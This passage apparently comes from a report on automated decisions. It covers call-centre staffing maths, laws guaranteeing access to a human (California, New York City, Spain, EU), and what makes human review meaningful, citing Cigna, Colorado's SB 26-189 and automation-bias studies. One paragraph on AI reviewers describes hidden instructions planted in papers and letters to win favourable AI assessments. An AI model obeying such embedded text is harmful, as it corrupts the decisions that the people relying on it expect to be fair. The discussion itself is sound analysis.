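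A single call is weak evidence about a line that receives millions. The agency said that service had improved a great deal and that the average time to answer had fallen from about half an hour at the start of 2025 to under ten minutes by the summer. Critics replied that the average counted people who accepted a call-back as if they had not waited. The office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, an opponent of the agency's staff cuts, made 50 test calls that June, and more than half never reached a person.

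Both accounts could be accurate. In a hypothetical group of 100 callers, 40 speak only to the voice agent, 30 hold for 16 minutes and speak to an employee, and 30 accept a call-back that comes an hour later. The average wait for the 60 who spoke to a person is eight minutes if each call-back counts as no wait, and 38 minutes if the hour counts. Neither average includes the other 40, some of whom may have wanted a person.

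### How many people it takes

Staffing affects waiting times in a way that surprises many managers. The usual tool for calculating the effect is the Erlang C formula, which grew out of the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang's work in the 1910s. It uses three numbers: the number of agents *c*, the average call length *s*, and the workload *a*, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by their average length in hours.

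In the example with the early exit, 60 people an hour ask for an employee. If each call lasts 12 minutes, including the notes afterwards, the workload is 60 × 0.2 = 12. Twelve agents would have to talk without a pause, and since calls arrive unevenly, they would never catch up after a busy spell. The agency needs more than 12. The chance that a caller has to wait at all is

*C* = *X* / (*X* + *Y*)

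where *X* = (*a*<sup>*c*</sup> / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*), and *Y* is the sum of *a*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. Two further results follow:

- average wait = *C* × *s* / (*c* − *a*)
- share of callers who wait longer than *t* = *C* × e<sup>−(*c* − *a*)*t*/*s*</sup>

| Agents | Average wait | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes | Average wait if calls rise by 10% |
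|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8.5 minutes | 46% | 20% | Grows without limit |
| 14 | 2.9 minutes | 21% | 4% | 11.5 minutes |
| 15 | 1.3 minutes | 9% | 0.8% | 3.6 minutes |
| 16 | 0.6 minutes | 4% | 0.1% | 1.6 minutes |

The fourteenth agent cuts the average wait by two thirds because the formula divides by the spare capacity, *c* − *a*, which doubles from one agent to two. At $30 an hour, that agent saves callers about five and a half hours of waiting for every hour worked. The fifteenth saves them another hour and a half, and also helps limit the queue on a busy day. A 10% rise in calls raises the workload to 13.2, so with only 13 agents the queue grows for as long as the rush lasts. An agency that sends out all its stop notices on the same day will cause such a rush.

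The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that their lengths vary widely, that any agent can take any call in the order received, and that nobody hangs up. In practice some callers do, which shortens the wait for everyone behind them, so a manager who sees a shorter queue than the formula predicts should check how many people left it. The formula also counts only agents who are on the phone or ready for a call. If training, breaks and leave take up a quarter of paid time, keeping 14 agents available requires employing 19.

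Organisations can shorten waits without hiring. Splitting the 14 agents into two teams of seven, each with half the calls, raises the average wait from 2.9 minutes to 7.4, because agents on one team can be idle while callers queue for the other. A shared queue backed by a few specialists avoids this. Passing on the case history helps even more. If it shortens each call by three minutes, the workload falls from 12 to 9, and 11 agents can answer in 1.9 minutes on average, faster than 14 could before.

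### Laws on reaching a person

In August 2024 the Biden administration announced that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would draft a rule letting customers of the companies it regulates reach a human by pressing a single button, but the bureau never published one. In 2025 two senators introduced a bill that would have made call-centre agents disclose whether they were AI and transfer customers to an American call centre on request. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the state's own bill, describes the federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

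California went ahead alone, and its governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The law gives companies 15 minutes to connect a customer to an employee, up from five in an early version of the bill, and leaves them several ways to avoid the limit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

It applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During their customer-service hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for an agent on every platform where they offer customer service. They must then make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give an appointment within one business day. The Senate committee's summary gives a one-hour limit for the appointment, but that limit is in neither the bill it analysed nor the final law. After the first connection, companies must also try to keep each further hold under 15 minutes and total hold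 time under an hour.

The time limit runs from when the customer asks for a person, so time spent with the chatbot beforehand doesn't count. Late changes also weakened the rule on how customers can ask. In June the bill required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to do so. The final law requires only a simple one, and a company complies if its system accepts commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests. A phone line that transfers anyone who says "agent" but never mentions the option might therefore be lawful.

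The exclusions matter more for consequential decisions. The law doesn't cover public agencies, so it would not help Joan. Credit bureaus are also exempt, so it would not help someone with a stranger's debt on her credit file. Nor would it help a patient disputing a hospital bill, or a job applicant, who isn't a customer. The law also excludes services that offer a free option with a chance to pay later. That clearly rules out a free email account, though its owner may lose access to everything else when a company locks it. The law's wording may also exclude paying customers of the same service.

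The definition of an agent covers an employee or contractor who provides "direct customer service." It does not require any power to act, so someone who can only read out the refusal qualifies.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a broader rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reported that it would apply to any company doing business in the city. It would also cover old-fashioned phone menus, which California's definition of a chatbot leaves out of the disclosure duty. Three practices would be illegal, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026):

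- failing to tell customers promptly that they are dealing with an automated system
- advertising customer service while repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to irrelevant menus or giving them wrong or useless answers
- failing to offer a single-step transfer to a person or, if nobody is available, instructions for reaching one

The customer would not have to give a reason or go through further automated steps, Infobae reported. If the queue was unreasonably long, the company could instead offer an email address, a form or a message service, and say when it would reply. A company that gave customers no such route would be presumed to be acting deceptively, though it could try to rebut this, according to the National Law Review. Companies would also have to keep records of their automated conversations for at least three years. Without those records, a regulator could hardly prove that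 a chatbot sent people in circles. AB 1609 does not require companies to keep such records.

The city first set the public hearing for 19 November but seems to have moved it. Legal 500 gave 18 December as the date of both the hearing and the comment deadline, and a city announcement reproduced in Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) also put the deadline in December. The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale.

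Spain passed a general customer-service law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, telecoms and banking. These businesses must let customers speak to a person on request and answer 95% of calls within three minutes. They must also resolve most complaints within 15 working days.

The EU's existing rules are narrower. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to offer users a means of contact that does "not solely rely on automated tools". Since June 2026, a separate directive has let customers buying financial services at a distance ask for a human when the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. They can ask before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. The European Commission proposed a wider consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026, but customers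 cannot rely on it until the European Parliament and the member states have agreed a text.

| Measure | Who must comply | Time to reach a person | Enforcement or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Private businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Good faith effort: 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Public prosecutors only; up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation |
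| New York City, proposed rule | Businesses serving consumers in the city | Single-step transfer; no fixed limit | $525, $1,050, then $3,500; compensation for customers |
| Spain, customer-service law | Large companies and basic services | 95% of calls within three minutes | Fines, after a year to adapt |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries | No fixed limit | In force |
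| EU, financial services directive | Sellers of financial services at a distance | No fixed limit | In application since June 2026 |
| EU, Digital Fairness Act | Not yet binding on anyone | Not yet binding | Proposed 11 November 2026 |

New York's rule may not cover every large company. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reported that it would exclude federally regulated businesses such as airlines and national banks, but the National Law Review treats whether it covers banks as an open question.

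### The case against a clock

Businesses have objected to these laws mainly because of cost. The California Chamber of Commerce warned of "massive costs" and rushed calls, and Reason, a libertarian publisher, also criticised rigid time limits. InternetWorks, a trade group, told the Senate committee that one set of rules could not fit a free app, a paid subscription, a business-to-business tool and an online marketplace. The final law exempts free apps and business-to-business tools.

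The queue example gives some idea of the cost. To answer at least 95% of calls in time, the agency would need 14 agents with a 15-minute limit, 16 with the original five-minute limit and 17 with Spain's three-minute limit. Moving from 15 minutes to five adds about 14% to the number of agents on the phone. That is a significant expense, but "massive" better describes the cost to a company that currently has hardly anyone answering. The stricter limits would also cost small teams proportionately more, which is one argument for exempting small businesses.

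The objection to rigidity is stronger. Even with 15 agents, about 0.8% of callers wait more than 15 minutes, which is three or four people in an eight-hour day of 480 calls. If every late call were a $10,000 violation, the operator of a well-run phone line could owe over $30,000 a day because of chance. Spain avoids this by setting the percentage of calls that must be answered in time instead of a limit for each call. American federal standards for cable companies have long done the same. Under them, an employee should answer within 30 seconds at least 90% of the time in normal conditions, measured each quarter.

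California instead uses a good-faith standard. A company complies if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to meet the limits, and it has a further defence if an emergency or other unforeseen event prevents compliance. This addresses the worry about bad luck but gives customers much less certainty than a percentage would. A company with 13 agents could say that its plan was reasonable and that it received more calls than expected. A prosecutor would need its staffing records and forecasts to show otherwise, and customers can't sue. New York's proposal has smaller fines but could become easier to enforce, because a separate bill before the city council, the POWER Act, might let customers and non-profit groups sue over violations.

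Rushed calls are also a fair concern. If agents cut each call from 12 minutes to 10 and one caller in five has to ring again as a result, 60 calls an hour become 72, which still take 12 hours of agents' time. The company gains nothing, and 12 people an hour have to call twice. A regulator could discourage this by also asking how often people call back about the same problem.

The unions that supported AB 1609 argued that chatbots fail on complicated problems and that customers lose hours of work trying to resolve simple ones. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union whose members would benefit from more call-centre jobs. Customers seem to agree with the unions up to a point. In a survey of 594 consumers that the Senate committee cited, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only 16% of that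 group would wait 11 minutes or more, so a 15-minute limit is longer than most people say they would wait.

Better software would make these duties cheaper. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI customer service could already do everything a human agent could and made no mistakes. If that were true at the average company, the number of callers asking for a human would gradually fall, and the company would need fewer agents. It would still have the real cost of staffing the line for callers who simply prefer a human.

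Adam Levitin's objection about staff who follow a script and have no authority is the hardest to answer. A company could comply with AB 1609 by hiring a contractor to answer in 14 minutes and repeat what the chatbot said. Supporters reply that companies should remain responsible for what their automated systems do, but that doesn't give the contractor any power to correct what the systems did. New York's ban on useless answers comes closer to meeting the objection, but the rule applies it to automated systems, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover an employee reading from a script. Levitin also warns that companies will pass the cost of complying on to customers through higher prices.

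A law could require that anyone who answers a call be able to open a dispute, give the caller a reference number and send the case to someone who must decide it by a fixed date. Under that rule, the agent who typed a note in Joan's case would have started a review. Requiring every agent to be able to reverse decisions would be expensive and probably unwise, since most calls don't need it and a careless agent could do damage.

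## Reviewing the decision so that it can change

Suppose the agent who takes Joan's call can open a dispute, and she sends in the warehouse's letter confirming that it never employed her. Three weeks later the agency upholds the stop. Its log of the review reads:

Reviewer 118, in the debt recovery unit, opened case 4471 at 10:42:07 and closed it at 10:42:51. The reviewer viewed the eligibility summary but not the employer's report, the claimant's statement or the letter from Northfield Storage. They upheld the decision, giving the reason as income above the limit.

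A person with the power to restore her benefit has now reviewed the case. He spent 44 seconds on it, opened one page that the software had produced, and copied the software's reason code as his own reason.

### Six conditions for a meaningful review

A meaningful review depends on six conditions, and the records usually show when one is missing. An auditor can therefore check whether a reviewer was able to think about a case properly, though nobody can see whether he really did.

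| Condition | How to check it | What its absence looks like in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | Try to change a result with the reviewer's login | Every reversal carries a supervisor's login; notes say "referred" and nothing follows |
| Access to the evidence | List the documents the reviewer can open | Reviewers open only the score or summary; the person's letter sits in another system |
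| Enough time | Divide the hours worked by the cases closed | Reviews take less time than reading the file would; dozens close in the same minute |
| Relevant skill | Compare training with the type of case | Staff without medical training uphold medical refusals; tribunals keep correcting the same mistake |
| Independence | See who made the first decision and who manages the reviewer | The same login appears on both decisions; the reviewer's manager has a savings target |
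| No penalty for disagreeing | Read the targets, and see what happens to staff who override | A reversal takes a form and a signature, while agreement takes one click |

One missing condition is enough to spoil a review. A doctor with time and the whole file cannot help a patient if only her manager can change the result. Joan's reviewer had the authority to change the result, but he did not open the evidence, and he worked for a debt-collection unit.

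*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues for a similar but more abstract list: an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, an understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Auditors can't measure intentions, but they can examine the overseer's targets and reporting lines, which tend to shape those intentions.

Extra work alone can penalize a reviewer for disagreeing. Suppose a reviewer must close 50 disputes in an eight-hour day. Upholding a decision takes him 5 minutes, but reversing one takes 20 because he has to fill out a form and get a supervisor's signature. He has time for at most 15 reversals. In the example of the agency's letters, 60% of the people who disputed a stop were right. At that rate, 30 of these 50 disputes would be valid, and even without being told to, he would have to reject at least 15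 of them to meet his target.

### Cigna, and how long it takes to read a file

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a review process in which doctors read almost nothing. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures it accepted for that diagnosis. When the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the journalists. They reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

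Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost claims and kept nobody from getting care, since patients had already been treated. That is a fair point about the care, but the system still left patients with the bills. Patients sued in California in 2023, and a federal judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so one doctor could have handled every refusal in less than a third of that time. If mismatched codes leave a doctor with nothing to read, as Cigna might argue, then the doctor's review adds nothing, and the company should tell patients that software refused their claims.

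The same arithmetic works as a test of any review. Let *p* be the number of pages in the file, *w* the words on a page, *v* the reading speed and *d* the time it takes to decide and write down reasons. A full review takes at least

*T* = *p* × *w* / *v* + *d*

Adults read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. The test results below assume that speed, 300 words a page and five minutes for the decision. The last two rows are invented cases.

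| Case | Pages | Time needed | Time recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim for a blood test, at Cigna's reported average | 1 | 6 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Joan's dispute | 4 | 10 minutes | 44 seconds |
| A benefit stop with a longer file | 12 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| A refused operation, with medical records | 60 | 80 minutes | 35 minutes |

A specialist who knows which of the 60 pages matter could do a decent job in 35 minutes, so that result only calls for a closer look. Expertise can't explain 1.2 seconds, which is enough time to read about five words.

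A regulator can run the test without screen logs. If six reviewers each work 35 hours a week and together close 2,100 cases in that week, they have an average of six minutes per case. But half the cases may get eleven minutes and the other half one. Passing the test also proves little, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept the software's output despite evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government software and compared them with research on how people actually behave. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight that the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for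 governments to adopt flawed systems. Before an agency launches a system, he would require it to show evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly warned in its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that badly designed oversight can create a false sense of security.

Newer experiments mostly support Green. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The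 trial is small, but the doctors were experts who had just learned about the technology's weaknesses.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations heavily favoured one group, people followed them up to 90% of the time. In a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the same year, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions and were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

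Reviewers seem to miss more errors when flagging one creates extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to supply the correct answer whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. The reviewer with 50 disputes a day has an even stronger incentive to avoid extra work. In the same study, people who distrusted AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

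Other evidence suggests that people do not always defer to automated systems. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who screened reports of possible neglect with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They were doing their real jobs and could also draw on the caller's account and the family's records, an advantage that most experimental subjects lack. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that people in the Netherlands were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert.

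The studies suggest that reviewers do better when they have evidence the software did not use, which is encouraging for appeals. In most of these experiments, people saw little besides the machine's suggestion, and nobody had complained. Joan's reviewer had a letter from the warehouse, and if he had opened it, he would hardly have needed to resist automation bias. But none of the experiments tested reviewers who had both an objection and new documents, so how many errors such reviewers would catch is unknown.

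An agency can also change the order in which a reviewer sees information. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared explanations with designs that make people think before they accept an AI system's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the designs less. A benefits reviewer could read the claimant's objection and documents, write a provisional view, and only then see the score.

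### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado has tried to write several of these conditions into law. Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 law that aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems but never took effect.

The law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The software's output materially influences a decision if it meets both parts of a test:

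- it is more than a trivial factor in making the decision
- it affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending

The material influence test excludes incidental and clerical uses. Unlike the EU's "solely automated" test, it gives an organisation no reason to hire a clerk to confirm 10,000 stops at 20 seconds each, because the software clearly influences those stops. The law firm ZwillGen points out that an organisation whose reviewers study every file independently might still argue that the software has no material influence.

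An organisation has to do four things for the people affected. First, it must tell them before the decision that it uses such software. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough, but such a notice would not reach someone like Joan, who has no contact with the agency when it compares her wages.

If the result is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also say how to get further details, including the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

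People can then ask how to see and correct wrong facts, but the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. A tenant can correct a false record of unpaid rent, but not the score that a program calculated from it.

Finally, they can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, have enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output". The statute therefore covers authority, evidence and skill, but doesn't mention time, independence or penalties. Still, a reviewer who had only 44 seconds could hardly meet the other requirements.

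The law has wide exceptions. It excludes technology used to prevent fraud, so a bank that closes an account on suspicion of fraud may have no duties to the customer under it. It exempts most health-care organisations, apart from their employment decisions, and treats insurers that fall under a separate Colorado insurance statute as already compliant, so it probably would not cover claim refusals like Cigna's. The law lists public benefits as a covered subject, but the state's lawyers have said that it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). They only encourage governments to comply, so Joan's agency could carry on as before.

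Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

### What the draft rules add

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office published a first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October. The revision changed the standards for reviewers, among other things, so the details in the August draft may change again before the rules become binding.

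The August draft fills most of the statute's gaps. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers may not steer him, and the organisation must protect him from retaliation. His reply must give reasons specific to the person's evidence, not just describe the system's general logic. The organisation has to record his identity, authority and training, when the review started and ended, what evidence he had and why he decided as he did. An auditor with those records could check nearly everything in the table of six conditions.

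The draft is weaker on what the reviewer must examine. The reviewer has to choose a type of review that could change the result. If the system seems to have malfunctioned, the reviewer can have it corrected and run again. If it lacked important information, the reviewer should weigh the person's own evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant loses her lease partly because of recorded violations. The record omits that the landlord had investigated some of them and cleared her, so the reviewer has to consider her proof of this.

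In another example, software refuses a shopper's application for a store credit card because of her low credit score. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly, and may stop there without looking at the underlying evidence. If the score is low because of a stranger's unpaid debt, the refusal is wrong even though the software worked properly, as in Joan's case. The shopper would first have to get the debt record corrected, and then ask the store to decide again. This example is also hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that reviewers consider the primary evidence.

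The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. That is poor evidence, because a reviewer could reverse every tenth case without opening the files. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the public hearing on 26 October raised the same issue and asked whether the test should be the quality of the review or a changed result.

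### When an organisation may refuse a review

Under the statute, people get a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for judging this:

- the type of review
- the size of the harm
- whether the harm is reversible
- how much the evidence could add
- the organisation's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical difficulty
- whether qualified reviewers are available

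The organisation has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable where the decision is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. The organisation can rebut this presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible, or could not change the result.

The last of these exceptions is easy to abuse, because an organisation can't know that someone's evidence couldn't affect the decision until it has looked at that evidence. A safer rule would let it refuse on this ground only after a person has read the objection, which is about half the work of a review in most cases.

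Delay may defeat more reviews than formal refusal does. An organisation can take 30 days to send the disclosure and, under the August draft, another 45 to finish the review, so the answer may come 75 days after the decision. Under the draft, organisations are to suspend the adverse result "where possible" in the meantime. A landlord can postpone the end of a lease, but he is unlikely to keep a flat empty that long for an applicant he has refused.

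### Objections and the xAI lawsuit

The US Chamber of Commerce accepts that the October draft improved on its predecessor but still considers it excessive. It objects mainly to the draft's presumption about material influence. The draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the software's output concerns the person, the decision-maker saw that output and the decision matches it. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool still triggers the presumption, so in the Chamber's view the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

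The Chamber is right about the statistics, because even a careful reviewer will usually agree with software that is usually correct. But the presumption affects only whether people get an explanation and a chance of review, not whether anyone broke the law. An organisation can rebut it with records of an independent assessment made at the time, which the organisation has and the applicant doesn't. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that, in one of the draft's examples, the presumption covers a promotion tool that scores candidates even if a manager also interviews them all. That seems reasonable, since the manager may have seen the scores before meeting anyone.

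Crenshaw argues that the draft demands more of human review than the statute, which he says requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the statutory definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the system and not default to its output. The Chamber's case is stronger on independence, which the statute does not mention.

The Chamber also wants organisations to name only categories of data sources, because tracing every source through several suppliers may be impossible. For someone in Joan's position, this would remove the employer's name, the most useful fact in the notice. A compromise would be to require organisations to name their direct supplier of the data and let her trace it back from there.

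The Chamber's request for more time, at least twelve months, is the easiest to support because businesses may see the final rules only days before they apply. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which is sensible but not binding. Consumer groups including EPIC argued at the same hearing for stronger rules. The rules were still proposals when Legal 500 published its account of the hearing on 3 November.

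Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's earlier law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on its side. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection. The new law dropped the duties on discrimination that xAI had challenged in several of these claims, but it kept duties to disclose information, which xAI could still challenge as compelled speech.

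Under a court order of 27 April, xAI can wait until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, including rules under a replacement law, to ask for an injunction. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that the attorney general in turn agreed not to enforce the 2024 law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. That promise refers to the old law, but Mondaq still described enforcement of the new one in October as subject to the litigation. If the state adopts its rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file. An organisation that waits for the outcome could be breaking the law in the meantime.

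### California's choice between opting out and appealing

Under regulations by California's privacy agency, people can opt out of automated technology in advance and have a business make significant decisions about them without it. Colorado gives them no such right, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes. The California regulations cover significant decisions including those about finance, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses that already use the technology for such decisions must comply by the same date, 1 January 2027.

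The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and have authority to overturn the decision, and must consider the output along with other relevant information, including whatever the person sends in.

Most businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs. For example, a lender's software might refuse 3,000 of 10,000 applicants. If 5% of all applicants opt out, employees have to decide 500 applications. If 5% of refused applicants appeal, they review 150. At $15 each, the opt-outs cost $7,500 and the appeals $2,250. But an appeal comes too late for someone who wanted to avoid the software altogether, such as an applicant with a stammer who has to answer questions for a speech-scoring program.

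Employers are also exempt from offering the opt-out and the appeal in some hiring and work-assignment decisions. The exemption applies if the employer uses the technology only to assess how well people can do the job, and ensures that it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant may therefore get only notice and access to information under this part of the rules.

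California's threshold is also higher, because its rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person with knowledge and authority analyses the output before deciding. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, recommended this to Colorado as a better model. It rewards businesses that put a competent person in charge from the start, but it brings back the incentive to exaggerate what that person does, and an applicant can't check the claim.

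### An AI system as the reviewer

If human reviewers are slow, expensive and inclined to agree with the software, an organisation might ask a second AI system to review the first one's decisions. There is a serious case for this, because a language model can read a 60-page file in seconds at any hour, treat the last file of the day the same way as the first, and spare people the wait in a queue.

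In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed stops, human reviewers catch 480 of the 800 errors, for a gain of $714,000 minus $276,000 for each day of delay. Suppose an AI system could review every file on the same day for $0.50 each, but would catch only 400 errors. If it reversed no correct stops, it would prevent $720,000 in wrongful losses for $5,000, a gain of $715,000. That is about the same as the gain from human reviewers who start at once, and $277,000 more than the gain from those who take a day, even though the AI system catches 80 fewer errors.

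Some evidence suggests that models apply rules more consistently than people. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a legal problem that researchers had earlier given to federal judges. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in about half of cases. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran found that an older model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while human judges had tended to do the opposite. Such consistency would be an improvement for a benefits claim that the rules clearly cover. It is less attractive when the rules give an absurd result and somebody ought to ask whether an exception is possible.

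A second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so buying a better reviewer from another supplier may not help much. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

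A human or AI reviewer that saw only the file would miss an error like the one in Joan's case. The power to collect new evidence probably matters more than whether the reviewer is a person, and an AI reviewer with that power could do better than a clerk without it.

New evidence can contain text written to influence a model. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment. A claimant could hide similar instructions in a letter by using white type on a white page. An employee reading the printed letter would not see them, so they could not affect the employee's decision.

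A human reviewer can be held accountable in ways that software can't. A claimant can question him at a hearing, and his employer can discipline him for closing cases unread. But the organisation is responsible for the outcome whether the reviewer is a person or software, and putting a human in the process can obscure that. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system he had little control over. A clerk who has 20 seconds to review each file is a good example.

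In 2024, Nevada proposed using a Google system to help decide appeals about unemployment benefits. Gizmodo reported that the system would read the transcript of each hearing and draft a decision, which a human referee would then check. Officials expected this to cut hours of work to as little as five minutes in some cases. A referee can read about four pages in five minutes, with no time left to think about them. Checking the draft against a 30-page transcript would take more than half an hour, so referees would save the most time on the cases they checked least.

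An AI review can't replace the human one under the laws described here. The EU's Article 22 and California's appeal both require a human reviewer. Colorado's August draft also bars covered technology from assisting in the review, although the statute does not count tools that only summarise, translate or organise documents as covered technology. A reviewer who uses such a summary should still open the original document.

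An agency could use the AI check earlier and let it decide only in the claimant's favour. In the example, it would cancel 400 wrong stops before anyone lost a payment. The other 9,600 people would get the letter naming the employer, and a person would review the cases of those who disputed the stop. The main new risk is overpayment. If the model wrongly cancelled 1% of the 9,200 correct stops, the agency would keep paying 92 people who no longer qualify.

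## Putting a reversal into effect and correcting the system

When the tribunal finds for Joan at the end of September, nothing changes in the agency's computers until somebody enters the ruling. By then the wrong result has spread over six months to the payment system, the debt ledger and the collections unit's files. A debt collector may have a copy, and so may another agency that used her eligibility to set her rent subsidy.

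### Carrying out the ruling

A clerk begins with Joan's eligibility record, which controls her payments. If he marks her as eligible from 1 October, the monthly $640 resumes but she doesn't get the six payments she missed, so he has to date the change from 1 April. That also closes the gap in her record, which matters if other help, such as a place on a housing list, depends on continuous entitlement.

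Some benefits have a limit on savings. The $3,840 in back pay could put Joan over it, and software that checks bank balances could then stop her payments. Supplemental Security Income, the American benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, avoids this by leaving back payments out of its savings test for nine months.

The debt of $1,920 is a separate record. Cancelling it in the ledger does not recall the copy that the collections unit sent to an outside firm in June, and the firm will keep writing to Joan until someone tells it to stop. If the state has taken her tax refund, someone has to return that too. The agency may also have found wages for January to March in its June comparison and recorded a second debt under a new case number. The tribunal ruled only on the March decision, so a clerk who does only what the ruling requires would leave the second debt in place.

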